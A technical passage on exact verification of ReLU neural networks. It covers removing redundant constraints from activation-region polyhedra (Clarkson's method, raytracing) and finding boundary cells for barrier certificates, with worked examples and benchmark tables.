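If the third neuron's bias is 0 instead of 1, the all-on cell has the rows x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. The third row follows from the other two. Reversing it gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and the point (0, 0) satisfies this and the other two rows. By the definition, the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 is therefore a boundary and the single point (0, 0) is a neighbouring cell. The loosened LP correctly shows that the row is redundant, because the largest value of −x₁ − x₂ is 0, which doesn't exceed the original bound of 0.

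Requiring the reversed system to have an interior repairs the reversal test. If the original cell is full-dimensional, row j defines a facet exactly when the system with row j reversed is also full-dimensional, which the margin LP can check. Without this repair, a search should still be safe because it only makes extra visits to flat cells, but it would miscount cells and neighbours.

In a deeper network, two activation patterns can differ in one neuron and both have cells, yet the cells may not be neighbours. Suppose a network with one input x has first-layer neurons with pre-activations x and x + 10, and a second-layer neuron with pre-activation 3·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 10) + 9. All three neurons are on when x ≥ ½. The first is off and the other two are on when x lies between −10 and −1, so a gap from −1 to ½ separates the two cells. Switching one neuron, recomputing the later rows and checking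 that the new pattern has a cell is therefore not enough to identify a neighbour. The redundancy LP avoids this mistake because it uses only the rows of the starting cell, where x ≥ ½ makes the row x ≥ 0 redundant.

### Duplicate rows

Two neurons may have rows that are positive multiples of each other. For example, if the three-neuron network gains a fourth neuron with pre-activation 2x₁, the all-on cell has both −x₁ ≤ 0 and −2x₁ ≤ 0. Each is redundant while the other is present, so a program that tests all the rows before deleting any would delete both, and the cell would then include points with negative x₁. Deleting each redundant row as soon as the test finds it, and testing the next row against those that remain, prevents this error.

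Duplicate constraints also affect how a program finds the neighbouring cell. Crossing x₁ = 0 switches both the first and fourth neurons, so the neighbour's activation pattern differs in two places. A program that keeps only one of the two rows must record both neurons with it. Otherwise, it will switch only one of them and get the pattern of a flat cell.

Equations can hide duplicates. Avis and Jordan give the system

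x₁ − 2x₂ + 3 = 0, x₁ ≥ 0, −x₁ + 4x₂ − 6 ≥ 0.

The two inequalities look different, but adding twice the equation to the second one gives x₁ ≥ 0. This can happen in verification when a property fixes some of the inputs, or when a verifier analyzes only the slice of a cell where the output is zero.

In a polyhedron that is not full-dimensional, deleting one redundant row can make another one necessary, even if neither is a copy of the other. Fukuda and colleagues assume full dimension to avoid this. The facets then determine the minimal list of rows, up to scaling, so once the duplicates are gone, the remaining redundant rows can all be removed at once.

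### Why some linear programming is unavoidable

Each cell of a network with N neurons needs N of these LPs, each with about N rows. For the 91 cells of the 20-neuron network, that is up to 1,820 LPs. A different, faster way to find redundant rows would be useful, but Avis, Fukuda and Picozzi show that no such method can be fast on every input unless linear programs can be solved equally fast.

Their argument turns a feasibility test into a redundancy test. To find out whether Ax ≤ d has a solution, add one variable x₀ and consider

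Ax ≤ d·x₀, together with x₀ ≤ 1.

The original system Ax ≤ d is feasible exactly when the row x₀ ≤ 1 is not redundant. If x solves the original system, then multiplying x by any positive x₀ solves the new rows for that x₀. Without the row x₀ ≤ 1, x₀ could therefore grow without limit, so the row is not redundant. Conversely, if the row is not redundant, some solution of the other rows has x₀ greater than 1, and dividing its x by x₀ gives a solution of the original system.

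The impossible pattern (on, on, off) becomes

x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ −x₀.

These rows force x₀ ≤ 0, so x₀ ≤ 1 is redundant and the pattern has no cell. For the all-on pattern, the last row is x₁ + x₂ ≥ −x₀ instead. Any positive x₀ satisfies it with x₁ = x₂ = 0, so x₀ ≤ 1 is needed and the cell exists.

Checking feasibility is as hard as optimisation, up to polynomial factors, because strong duality lets a solver find an optimal solution and a proof of its optimality by solving one system of inequalities. Redundancy removal and linear programming are therefore polynomially equivalent. This equivalence doesn't restrict the number or size of the LPs a method solves, so there is still plenty of room for practical savings.

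### Clarkson's algorithm

In 1994 Kenneth Clarkson published a method that keeps the LPs small. The usual procedure starts with all the rows and deletes the redundant ones. Clarkson's starts with none and adds only rows that it has proved necessary. It requires a full-dimensional cell and a point z in its interior, both of which come from the margin LP, and it runs as follows once duplicates are gone:

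1. Start with an empty set E of rows known to be necessary. All rows are undecided.
2. Pick an undecided row j and run the redundancy LP against the rows of E only.
3. If the optimum is at most dⱼ, row j is redundant. Discard it and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise the LP returns a point x* that violates row j and satisfies every row of E. Follow the straight line from z to x*, and find the first row k whose hyperplane it crosses.
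5. Row k is necessary. Add it to E and return to step 2. If k is not j, row j is still undecided.

Step 3 is safe because a row that follows from some of the rows also follows from all of them. In step 5, row k can't already be in E, because the line starts strictly inside every row of E and ends at a point that satisfies them all, so it crosses none of them on the way. The line crosses row j before it reaches x*, so there is always a first crossing.

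In the all-on cell, let z = (1, 1) and suppose the first row tested is the redundant row −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1. E is empty, so the LP's only constraint is the loosened bound −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2, and it might return (−2, 0). The line from (1, 1) to (−2, 0) crosses x₁ = 0 a third of the way along and x₁ + x₂ = −1 three quarters of the way along, so the row x₁ ≥ 0 enters E. A second LP for the same row might return (0, −2). By symmetry, the line to that point crosses x₂ = 0 first, so x₂ ≥ 0 also enters E. With both facets in E, the third LP has optimum 0, which is below the row's bound of 1, so the row is redundant and the method has decided three rows with three LPs.

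Every LP settles the fate of one row, so m rows never need more than m LPs. If s of the rows are necessary, no LP has more than s rows plus the loosened one. Fukuda and colleagues put the total running time, for n variables, at the order of

m · LP(s, n) + s · m · n,

where LP(s, n) is the time for one LP with s constraints and the second term pays for following the lines. The row-by-row method costs about m · LP(m, n). For a cell with 500 rows and 4 facets, Clarkson's method solves 500 LPs with at most 5 rows each, whereas the row-by-row method starts with LPs of 500 rows. If every row is a facet, the LPs still start small and reach full size only near the end.

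Avis and Jordan compared Clarkson's method with the row-by-row method, using exact arithmetic on one processor core. Some of their inputs were lists of points instead of inequalities, for which the equivalent task is to delete points that are not corners.

| Input | Dimension | Items in | Items kept | Clarkson | Row by row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a sphere | 3 | 20,001 | 20,000 | 1,899 s | 4,833 s |
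| Random points in a cube | 100 | 500 | 500 | 6,747 s | 15,067 s |
| Inequalities (ucube) | 6 | 40,000 | 3,551 | 729 s | 8,515 s |
| Inequalities (ducube) | 6 | 40,000 | 261 | 83 s | 2,814 s |

Clarkson's method was a little over twice as fast when almost no rows were redundant, and 34 times as fast when more than 99% were. The two methods came from different software libraries with different LP code, which may explain part of the gap. The trend across the table is more informative than any single ratio, and it favours Clarkson's method for cells with few inputs and many neurons.

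Avis and Jordan also point out a case that the original description omits, in which the line in step 4 reaches several hyperplanes at the same point and one of them belongs to a weakly redundant row. They suggest searching further among the tied rows. Moving z slightly also breaks the tie in almost every case, unless the hyperplanes are duplicates.

### Raytracing

Clarkson's method follows a line only after an LP has supplied a target. In *Efficient Elimination of Redundancies in Polyhedra using Raytracing*, Maréchal and Périn follow the lines first. From a point z inside the polyhedron, they send one ray perpendicular to each row's hyperplane. The first hyperplane that a ray reaches belongs to a necessary row. Only the rows whose hyperplanes no ray reaches first remain undecided and need an LP.

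The ray for row j leaves z in the direction aⱼ. It reaches the hyperplane of row i after

τᵢ = (dᵢ − aᵢ·z) / (aᵢ·aⱼ)

steps of length |aⱼ|, provided that aᵢ·aⱼ is positive; otherwise it never gets there. The smallest τᵢ identifies the row it reaches first. All of the products aᵢ·aⱼ together form a single matrix product, which is cheap compared with hundreds of LPs.

From z = (1, 1) in the all-on cell, the three rays do the following:

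- The ray for x₁ ≥ 0 goes left. It reaches x₁ = 0 after a distance of 1 and x₁ + x₂ = −1 after a distance of 3, so x₁ ≥ 0 is a facet.
- The ray for x₂ ≥ 0 goes down and, by symmetry, shows that x₂ ≥ 0 is a facet.
- The ray for x₁ + x₂ ≥ −1 goes diagonally towards the origin. It reaches x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 together at (0, 0), after about 1.41, and the third line only after about 2.12.

One row is left, and one LP shows that it is redundant. The row-by-row method would have used three.

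The rays also provide witnesses. Extending the first ray slightly past x₁ = 0, for example to (−1, 1), gives a point that violates x₁ ≥ 0 and no other row. This point lies inside the neighbouring cell, so a search can start exploring that cell from there. In general the point should be close to the facet, because in a deep network the rows from later layers change on the other side.

A row that no ray reaches first may still define a facet. For example, the cell of (on, off, on) has rows x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ −1. From (5, −2), the ray for x₁ ≥ 0 travels left and meets the line x₁ + x₂ = −1 at (1, −2), before it gets to x₁ = 0. The other two rays reach their own lines first. No ray reaches x₁ = 0 first, so an LP has to find that facet, which is the segment from (0, −1) to (0, 0) and one of the cell's three.

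Ties must be handled as carefully as in Clarkson's method. If the third neuron's bias is 0, the diagonal ray from (1, 1) reaches all three lines at the origin, and a program that accepted every tied row would keep a redundant one. Starting from (2, 1) avoids the tie, because the diagonal ray then reaches the line x₂ = 0 first.

In Maréchal and Périn's experiments, raytracing greatly reduced the number of calls to the simplex method and made removing redundant rows considerably faster. The gain depends on how many rows are necessary, because a ray can show that a row is necessary but not that it is redundant. Yu and Monniaux chose the method for polyhedra in which most rows were necessary. In a cell with two inputs and 500 neurons, most rows are redundant, so the rays might confirm 4 rows and leave 496 to test with LPs. Raytracing combines well with Clarkson's method in this case, because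 the rays can fill Clarkson's set E at the start, and each remaining LP then has only a few rows.

Yu and Monniaux ran their version in floating-point arithmetic and treated any row they couldn't decide as redundant. This is safe for their purpose, enclosing all the states a program can reach, because deleting a necessary row only makes the polyhedron larger. On about 1.75 million polyhedra, they lost a face to rounding errors in only 3 cases, and they then added exact checks to prevent those. For a neural network verifier, the safe choice depends on the task. An upper bound on the output remains valid if a necessary row is deleted, since the maximum over a larger set can't be smaller. A search across facets should keep every doubtful row, because a missing facet could hide a neighbouring cell that contains a violation, while an unnecessary row only leads to a wasted visit.

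### Testing rows in parallel

Duplicate rows also cause errors when the row-by-row LPs are divided among processors. If two rows are identical, one processor can delete the first while another deletes the second, and the constraint is lost even though each deletion was correct by its own test. Avis and Jordan's parallel method therefore prepares the system first.

The program first solves the margin LP to check whether the polyhedron is full-dimensional. If it isn't, the processors look for inequalities that always hold with equality, and the program uses these to eliminate variables until the remaining system is full-dimensional. It then divides each row by its greatest common divisor, sorts the rows so that identical ones are adjacent, and deletes the duplicates. After that, each test is independent of the others. A polyhedron that was full-dimensional from the start needs the margin LP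 and one more LP per row. If it wasn't, a weakly redundant row can take three LPs.

On the 20,001 points of the sphere, the time fell from 4,833 seconds on one core to 830 on 8 cores and 51 on 160. The time for the 100-dimensional problem fell from 15,067 seconds to 203 on 160 cores. Gains beyond 32 cores were smaller on many inputs, possibly because every processor repeats the same start-up work. On the most redundant input in the table, the parallel run took 145 seconds on 160 cores, while Clarkson's method took 83 seconds on one core. Each LP in Clarkson's method depends on the rows found so far, and Avis and Jordan knew of no public parallel version.

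A verifier usually has many cells to process, so a simpler approach is to assign each processor a whole cell and run the best sequential method there. Concurrent tasks may then reach the same region by different routes. *A task-based approach to parallel parametric linear programming solving* (Coti, Monniaux and Yu, 2020) addresses this problem for a closely related search.

### Detection without linear programs

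Some redundant rows can be found without solving a linear program. Commercial and academic LP solvers look for them in a stage called presolve, which shrinks a problem before the main algorithm starts. *Distributed Parallel Structure-Aware Presolving for Arrowhead Linear Programs* (2026) describes a check for parallel rows, whose coefficients are the same up to scale. The presolver divides each row by its first coefficient and computes a hash, a short number that is equal for equal rows. It then compares only the rows whose hashes match, instead of checking every pair.

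For inequalities, the sign of the divisor matters. The rows x₁ ≥ 0 and −x₁ ≥ −1 have the same coefficients after each is divided by its coefficient of x₁, but they bound x₁ from opposite sides, and both may define facets. If two parallel rows bound the cell from the same side, the program can keep only the tighter one. In exact arithmetic, this removes all duplicates from a full-dimensional cell, so it's a natural first step before Clarkson's method or raytracing.

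Presolve can also run on graphics processors. *GPU-Accelerated Presolving for Linear Programming* (2026) reports that this made it more than ten times faster, although developers had long regarded presolve as inherently sequential. Finding linearly dependent equations is hard to parallelize, so the paper proposes leaving that step to the CPU. For a cell with few inputs, a verifier can also use interval arithmetic to delete rows when simple bounds over the input set show that they always hold.

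None of these checks finds every redundant row. In the all-on cell, comparing parallel rows misses x₁ + x₂ ≥ −1 because no other row is parallel to it. The lower bounds of 0 on x₁ and x₂ show that it is redundant, but bounds aren't enough for x₁ + x₂ ≥ −5 in Maréchal and colleagues' example, which follows only from a weighted sum of two rows that each involve more than one variable.

Another option is to compute the corners of the polyhedron. Once both the corners and the inequalities are known, redundant entries are easy to remove from either list. However, a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, so even the box of allowed inputs for an image has too many to compute. This method is practical only for a small number of inputs, or for unusual shapes with few corners.

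### Avoiding redundant rows from the start

Redundancy is worst when a computation eliminates variables. For example, a verifier might compute the full set of outputs that a cell can produce, instead of a bound on one output. This set contains every y such that y = Px + q for some x in the cell. It is a projection, so computing it means eliminating x. The classic method, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, removes one variable at a time. It pairs every inequality that bounds the variable from above with every inequality that bounds it from below, and each pair produces a new inequality.

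Maréchal and colleagues' example comes from such a step. Adding −x₃ ≥ −10 to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 5 eliminates x₃ and produces the redundant row, x₁ + x₂ ≥ −5. On larger problems, the number of rows can grow severely. Avis and Jordan eliminated one variable from a system of 3,551 inequalities in six variables and got 3,134,438 rows, of which 17,947 were necessary. Clarkson's method took more than eight days to find them.

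Maréchal and colleagues avoid most of this work by eliminating all the unwanted variables at once. Every inequality that the original rows imply is a non-negative combination of them, so they search over the multipliers and require the unwanted variables to cancel. They also scale each combination so that its slack at a chosen interior point is exactly 1. For any other point x, an LP finds the scaled combination with the smallest slack at x. Along a ray from the interior point, all the slacks start at 1 and change at constant rates, so the combination with the smallest slack is the one whose hyperplane the ray reaches first. As in raytracing, that combination is a necessary row, unless the ray reaches several hyperplanes at the same point. They solve the LP for all x together, as a parametric linear program, and the result has no redundant rows to remove. On large or dense polyhedra, this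 was up to several orders of magnitude faster than their earlier Fourier–Motzkin code.

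## How are the cells that the boundary crosses found?

A program that can list a cell's facets can visit a network's cells one after another. To check a barrier certificate or a decision boundary, it only needs to visit the boundary cells, which contain points where the output is zero. It can find them by following the zero level set from cell to cell, using LPs to decide which facets to cross.

### Visiting every cell

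*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* starts at an input inside some cell and runs the network there to get the cell's activation pattern. It writes down the cell's inequalities, removes the redundant ones, and works out the pattern on the far side of each remaining facet. It adds any new patterns to a list of cells to process, and the search ends when the list is empty.

For a network with one hidden layer, Xu and colleagues' program switches each neuron in turn and tests whether the new pattern is feasible, without a separate search for facets. It stores every pattern it has tested, so it solves at most one LP per pattern. In a deeper network, the program first visits the cells that the first layer alone creates. The second layer's pre-activations are affine inside each of these cells, so the same search works for that layer's neurons, and then for each later layer inside the smaller cells.

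This search reaches every cell of a one-layer network if no two neurons' hyperplanes coincide. A straight line from a point inside the starting cell to a point inside any other cell then crosses the hyperplanes one at a time, after a small adjustment to the end point. Each crossing switches one neuron, and the program tests every such switch. The line stays inside any convex region that contains both of its ends, so Xu and colleagues can limit the search to a box without losing any of the cells in it. Before starting, they use two LPs per neuron to discard the neurons whose hyperplanes miss the box. Simple arithmetic would be enough, because an affine function on a box is smallest at the corner where each coordinate takes whichever end value lowers the function.

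In a deep network, crossing one facet can switch several neurons at once. For example, in a network with one input x, first-layer pre-activations x and −x, and a second-layer neuron with pre-activation ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, all three neurons switch at x = 0. RPM handles this by keeping the states of neurons whose rows differ from the crossed facet's row and recomputing the states of neurons whose rows match it or are empty.

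A traversal can stop at the first violation it finds, and it only has to keep the patterns in memory. RPM's largest example is an image-based system for steering aircraft along a runway, with about 100,000 cells. However, most cells may be irrelevant to the property. In *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023), Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues verified a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. A layer of that size can cut the plane into up to 524,801 cells, but the zero level crossed only 548.

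Boundary cells are also enough to check a barrier certificate B against the initial and unsafe sets. If the initial set is connected and B is never zero on it, B has the same sign throughout, so evaluating it at one point gives that sign. Ren and colleagues use this argument for both sets.

### Following the zero level

On a given cell, write the output as y = p·x + q. The boundary LP is a feasibility test with one extra equation:

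find x such that Ax ≤ d and p·x + q = 0.

If it has a solution, the cell is a boundary cell. The facet LP then checks whether the zero level reaches a particular side of the cell, by turning row j into an equation:

find x such that aⱼ·x = dⱼ, aᵢ·x ≤ dᵢ for every other row i, and p·x + q = 0.

A solution lies on the hyperplane of row j, and the network's output there is zero. Because the network is continuous, the formula for any other cell containing that point also gives zero there, so the search should continue in those cells.

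Five of the seven cells of the three-neuron network are boundary cells. Starting from the all-on cell and crossing x₂ = 0 first, the facet LPs give:

| Current cell | Row made an equation | Point found | Next cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | x₁ = 0 | (0, ½) | off, on, on |
| on, on, on | x₂ = 0 | (½, 0) | on, off, on |
| on, on, on | x₁ + x₂ = −1 | none | none |
| on, off, on | x₁ = 0 | none | none |
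| on, off, on | x₂ = 0 | (½, 0) | on, on, on (already visited) |
| on, off, on | x₁ + x₂ = −1 | (2, −3) | on, off, off |
| on, off, off | x₁ = 0 | none | none |
| on, off, off | x₂ = 0 | none | none |
| on, off, off | x₁ + x₂ = −1 | (2, −3) | on, off, on (already visited) |

The zero level leaves the all-on cell through both of its facets. On one side, it passes through (on, off, on) into (on, off, off), where it follows the line x₁ = 2 downward forever. The other side is the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped, so the zero level passes through (off, on, on) into (off, on, off). The search never enters the remaining two cells because the output is never zero there. In (off, off, on), a zero output would require x₁ + x₂ = 1, but neither input is positive in that cell. In (off, off, off), the output is always −2.

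If the input set is the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, its inequalities go into both LPs. The search then finds only three boundary cells, because the zero level leaves the square before it reaches the outer two.

The facet LP also filters out most redundant rows. It has no solution for the redundant row of the all-on cell, so the search needs no separate redundancy test. A weakly redundant row can still pass and lead the search to a flat cell.

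### Starting from a grid

In 2023, Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues studied control barrier functions, which are barrier certificates for systems whose controller can choose inputs to keep the state safe. Their method divides the state space into a grid of boxes instead of following the zero level. For each box, their program computes a lower and an upper bound on the network's output. If the bounds have the same sign, the box contains no zero and the program discards it.

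In each remaining box, the program computes bounds on every neuron's pre-activation, layer by layer. A neuron is unstable if its bounds allow it to be either on or off. With u unstable neurons, there are 2ᵘ candidate patterns. The program solves the boundary LP within the box to remove the patterns whose cells contain no zero there.

For the three-neuron network on the square, a single box leaves all three neurons unstable, so there are eight candidates. The LP keeps three of them. Cutting the square into four unit boxes reduces the number of candidates to three, if a neuron whose lower bound is exactly zero counts as on. The program discards the lower-left box because the output there is between −2 and −1, and each of the other boxes has one candidate. All three candidates are boundary cells.

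A finer grid leaves fewer unstable neurons in each box but has more boxes. With ten divisions per side, a grid has 100 boxes in two dimensions and 100 million in eight. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the system's dimension affects running time more than anything else.

Depth also increases the running time. In three dimensions, a network with one layer of 128 neurons and 5,695 boundary cells took 185 seconds. A network with the same number of neurons in two layers of 64 had 6,545 boundary cells but took 11,749 seconds, almost all of it spent finding the cells. The search probably takes longer because the bounds become looser from layer to layer, which leaves more neurons unstable and produces many candidates that the LPs then have to reject.

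### A breadth-first search with two LPs

*SEEV* (Synthesis with Efficient Exact Verification; Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the grid with a search along the zero level. To find a first boundary cell, it takes one point in the initial set and one in the unsafe region, so that the output has opposite signs at the two points. It then repeatedly halves the segment between them and solves the boundary LP for the cell that contains the midpoint, until one of these LPs has a solution.

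From there the search has a simple loop:

1. Take the next pattern from the queue and solve its boundary LP. If there is no solution, discard the pattern.
2. Otherwise record the cell, and solve the facet LP for each neuron.
3. Wherever a facet LP has a solution, switch that neuron alone and add the new pattern to the queue.

Each newly found boundary cell of a network with N neurons requires solving one boundary LP and N facet LPs. To save time, Zhang and colleagues replace the cell's inequalities in one of the tests with a box that contains the cell. This makes the LP easier to solve and can add false candidates, but it can't lose a true one.

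Although the search switches one neuron at a time, it can cross points where several must switch together, such as x = 0 in the deep network above, because its LPs accept flat cells. Suppose that the output is zero at x and that k neurons have pre-activation zero there. ReLU(0) is 0 whether a neuron counts as on or off, so x belongs to the cells of all 2ᵏ patterns that these neurons allow. A chain of single switches links any two of those patterns, and x satisfies both LPs at every step. The disadvantage is that the search also visits flat cells and cells that the zero level touches only at a corner.

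### Searching only cells with a full slice

Ren and colleagues apply a stricter test. In n dimensions, they accept a cell only if the part of it where the output is zero has dimension n − 1. In the plane, this part must be a segment or a line, not just a point. The accepted cells still cover the whole boundary if the network is positive inside the safe region and the region has no isolated points or thin whiskers.

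They also find their first cell by halving a segment, but they only run the network at each midpoint and keep the half whose ends have outputs of opposite sign. On the three-neuron network, the segment from (−1, −1) to (2, 2) has outputs −2 and 7 at its ends. The midpoint (½, ½) has output 1, so it replaces (2, 2). The next midpoint, (−¼, −¼), has output −1.5 and replaces (−1, −1). The third, (⅛, ⅛), has output −½, which leaves the segment from (⅛, ⅛) to (½, ½). Every pre-activation is positive on the smallest box that contains both ends, so the only candidate is the all-on pattern. If some neurons are still unstable when the segment is short enough, the program tests every combination of their states.

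The search then removes the redundant rows of the current cell by raytracing and solves a facet LP for each remaining row. In two dimensions it can stop after finding four facets that the zero level meets, because a line meets the edge of a convex polygon in at most two points (unless it runs along a side), and each point belongs to at most two sides. When a facet LP returns a point, the search lists every pattern the point allows and tests each pattern's slice. This lets it handle neurons that switch together without having to pass through flat cells.

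The number of patterns to test depends on which point the solver returns. A corner of a slice in six dimensions has at least five tight rows besides the zero-level equation. If those rows come from five different neurons, there are at least 2⁵ = 32 patterns to test. A point in the middle of the side that two cells' slices share usually has one tight row, so there are only two patterns to test. A facet LP that maximises a margin in the other rows would find such a point. But it would skip contacts at corners, so it could miss parts of a boundary that meet only there.

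### One LP instead of two per row

Ren and colleagues' dimension test, with its two LPs per row, takes 52 LPs per pattern in a network with 24 neurons. The margin LP can usually give the same answer on its own if the zero-level equation has no margin:

maximise t subject to p·x + q = 0, aᵢ·x + t ≤ dᵢ for every row i, and t ≤ 1.

Assume that p is not zero, and that rows without variables have been checked separately and left out. If the best t is positive, the optimal x is in the interior of the cell and the output at x is zero. A small ball around x lies inside the cell, and the points in the ball where the output is zero form a disc of dimension n − 1, so the slice has the required dimension. In the all-on cell of the three-neuron network, the best t is ¼, at the point (¼, ¼).

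Suppose that the slice has dimension n − 1 but the best t is zero. Then some row must hold with equality on the whole slice, because if each row held with strict inequality at some point of the slice, the average of those points would satisfy every row strictly, and t would be positive. A set of dimension n − 1 lies in only one hyperplane, so the hyperplane of that row must be the zero level, and the row must be a multiple of the output equation.

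One margin LP can therefore replace the dimension test whenever no row of the cell is a multiple of p·x + q = 0. The program can check this by comparing coefficients, without a solver. The margin LP can fail when the zero level runs along a facet. For example, y = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) equals x₁, and its zero level is the line where both neurons switch. On the cell x₁ ≥ 0, the margin LP gives t = 0 although the slice is a full line.

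Even this case doesn't need more LPs. A row that is a multiple of the output equation holds automatically wherever the output is zero, so the program can leave it out of the margin LP. The best t is then positive exactly when the slice has dimension n − 1. In floating-point arithmetic, comparing coefficients requires a tolerance, but so does the original test, which checks whether two optimal values are equal.

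The comparison also catches a case that Ren and colleagues' test lets through. If two rows are multiples of the output equation and point in opposite directions, the cell is flat and lies entirely in the zero level. Ren and colleagues accept such cells and consider them harmless, but they can cause a false alarm. Consider

y = 3ReLU(x₂) − 3ReLU(−x₂) − ReLU(x₂ + 10) + 10,

which equals 2x₂ wherever x₂ is above −10. The pattern (off, off, on) is possible only where x₂ = 0, and its formula is y = −x₂, with the wrong slope. If states move upwards across this line, y increases, but a check based on the flat cell would report that it decreases. The coincidence needs exact weights and is therefore unlikely in a trained network. Still, rejecting these cells costs nothing.

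### Boundaries in several pieces

A search along the zero level reaches only the connected piece it starts on. Ren and colleagues' proof that they find every accepted cell assumes that the zero level is connected. That assumption fails for y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) − 1, whose zero level consists of the two lines x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1. On the cell x₁ ≥ 0, the facet LP has no solution because it requires both x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 0, so the search ends after one cell without finding the line x₁ = −1.

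For a barrier certificate, one piece of the boundary can be enough. Suppose that the initial states have x₁ ≥ 2 and the unsafe states have x₁ between −½ and ½. The line x₁ = 1 separates the two sets, and trajectories are continuous, so a trajectory can't get from an initial state to an unsafe one without crossing that line. If every state on the line moves towards larger x₁ or along the line, the system is safe whatever happens at x₁ = −1. Similarly, Ren and colleagues note that only one connected component of the set where B is non-negative needs to contain the initial states, exclude the unsafe ones and trap every trajectory that starts in it.

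SEEV assumes that the initial set and the unsafe region are each connected, and it searches the piece of the zero level that separates them. Zhang and colleagues prove that the search covers this whole piece once it starts there. If either set has several parts, such as two separate obstacles, they repeat the search for each part.

A segment from an initial state to an unsafe one must cross the separating piece, but it may cross other pieces first. For instance, the certificate could be negative on a small island of harmless states inside the safe region. Halving the segment might then lead to the edge of the island, and the search would follow that edge without reaching the separating piece. A verifier can avoid this by finding every zero on the segment and starting a search from each. The zeros are easy to find because a ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of one variable along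 a straight line.

No such shortcut exists for a classifier's decision boundary, because an input set can contain several separate regions where the classifier gives a different answer, and tracing the edge of one does not reveal the others. To rule out other regions, a verifier has to cover the whole input set, as both the full traversal and the grid method do.

### How fast the searches are

Zhang and colleagues compared SEEV with the grid method on four systems. These are some of the results, with times that include checking the boundary cells as well as finding them:

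| Inputs | Hidden layers | Boundary cells | SEEV | Grid method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 512 | 15 | 3.3 s | 631 s |
| 3 | 1 of 128 | 5,778 | 20.6 s | 207 s |
| 6 | 4 of 8 | 4,918 | 60.1 s | 298.7 s |
| 8 | 2 of 8 | 73 | 0.54 s | over 3 hours |
| 8 | 4 of 16 | 3,984 | 22.4 s | over 3 hours |

The gap is widest in eight dimensions, where a grid requires the most computation. Still, in the 2023 experiments, the grid method verified one-layer networks for the same eight-dimensional system in 3.72 seconds with 8 neurons and 35.05 seconds with 16. The networks on which it exceeded three hours were deeper.

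SEEV also reduces the number of boundary cells during training by adding a penalty when nearby training points close to the zero level have different activation patterns. For a spacecraft docking problem with six state variables, a strong penalty cut the boundary cells of a network with four layers of 8 neurons from 6,371 to 627, and the certificate still covered as much of the safe region. Without the penalty, a network with two layers of 16 neurons had so many boundary cells that verification timed out. It had 204,175 boundary cells with a weak penalty and 13,930 with a strong one. When a verifier's running time depends on the number of cells, changing the network this way can help more than solving each LP faster.

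Ren and colleagues tested 24 certificates and reached a verdict on all of them, verifying 17 and refuting 7. Their comparison is with the 2023 grid method, not with SEEV:

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Boundary cells | Time to find them | Total time | Grid method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 32 | 48 | 3.64 s | 3.89 s | 24.10 s |
| 2 | 1 of 128 | 188 | 204.62 s | 204.78 s | 198.17 s |
| 3 | 1 of 96 | 2,584 | 415.72 s | 469.53 s | 1,377 s |
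| 4 | 2 of 24 | 11,522 | 22,561 s | 22,571 s | out of memory |
| 6 | 2 of 8 | 687 | 46.40 s | 347.72 s | 4,381 s |
| 6 | 2 of 12 | 7,728 | 31,100 s | 31,113 s | out of memory |

Ren and colleagues' method was faster in every case that both methods finished, except the two-dimensional network with 128 neurons. The grid method ran out of memory on six certificates. Part of the improvement comes from Ren and colleagues' safety condition rather than the search, because the condition avoids the separate checks of boundary cell intersections that the grid method needs.

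Finding the cells took most of the time in nearly every run. In the slowest run, on the six-dimensional system with two layers of 12 neurons, finding them took all but 13 seconds of more than eight and a half hours. The main exception was the smallest six-dimensional network, where checking the 687 cells took much longer than finding them.

In two dimensions, the number of boundary cells grew roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, from 48 with 32 neurons to 188 with 128. The time per cell grew much faster, increasing about 14-fold from 0.08 to 1.09 seconds. The dimension test would explain this, because with more neurons it solves more LPs and each LP is larger. In the slowest six-dimensional run, each cell took about 4 seconds although the network had only 24 neurons. More facets per cell and more patterns per facet probably account for much of that time.

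No published test compares SEEV directly with Ren and colleagues' method. The closest comparison uses results from two one-layer networks with three inputs. SEEV took about 0.004 seconds per boundary cell with 128 neurons, including the checks, while Ren and colleagues' method took 0.16 seconds per cell with 96 neurons just to find the cells. The ratio of about 45 is only a rough guide because the systems, computers and code were different. Part of the gap may come from the solver, because Ren and colleagues ran their optimisation problems, including the LPs, through NLopt, a library for general non-linear optimisation. The number of LPs probably matters too, and replacing the dimension test with a single margin LP would remove most of them.

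## How can the structure of the network make the linear programs cheaper?

Searching through a network's cells can require solving thousands of LPs, most of which are similar because they cover the same part of the input space and neighbouring cells have nearly the same constraints. A verifier can therefore replace some LPs with simple arithmetic, start others from an earlier solution, and solve large groups of them together.

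### Neurons that cannot switch

Suppose the input set is a box with centre c, where input i can differ from cᵢ by at most rᵢ. Over this box, the affine function g·x + h takes every value between

g·c + h − Σ|gᵢ|rᵢ and g·c + h + Σ|gᵢ|rᵢ.

Moving input i away from the centre changes the function by at most |gᵢ|rᵢ in either direction. The inputs vary independently, so these changes can all reach their limits at the same corner, and the function's range is its value at the centre plus or minus the sum of the |gᵢ|rᵢ terms. If both ends of this range have the same sign, the neuron cannot switch anywhere in the box, and no LP is needed.

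Take the three-neuron network and a box with centre (0.4, −0.1) and radius 0.2 in both inputs:

| Pre-activation | At the centre | Weighted radii | Range | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | on |
| x₂ | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.1 | can switch |
| x₁ + x₂ + 1 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 to 1.7 | on |

Only one neuron can switch, which leaves two patterns to consider instead of eight.

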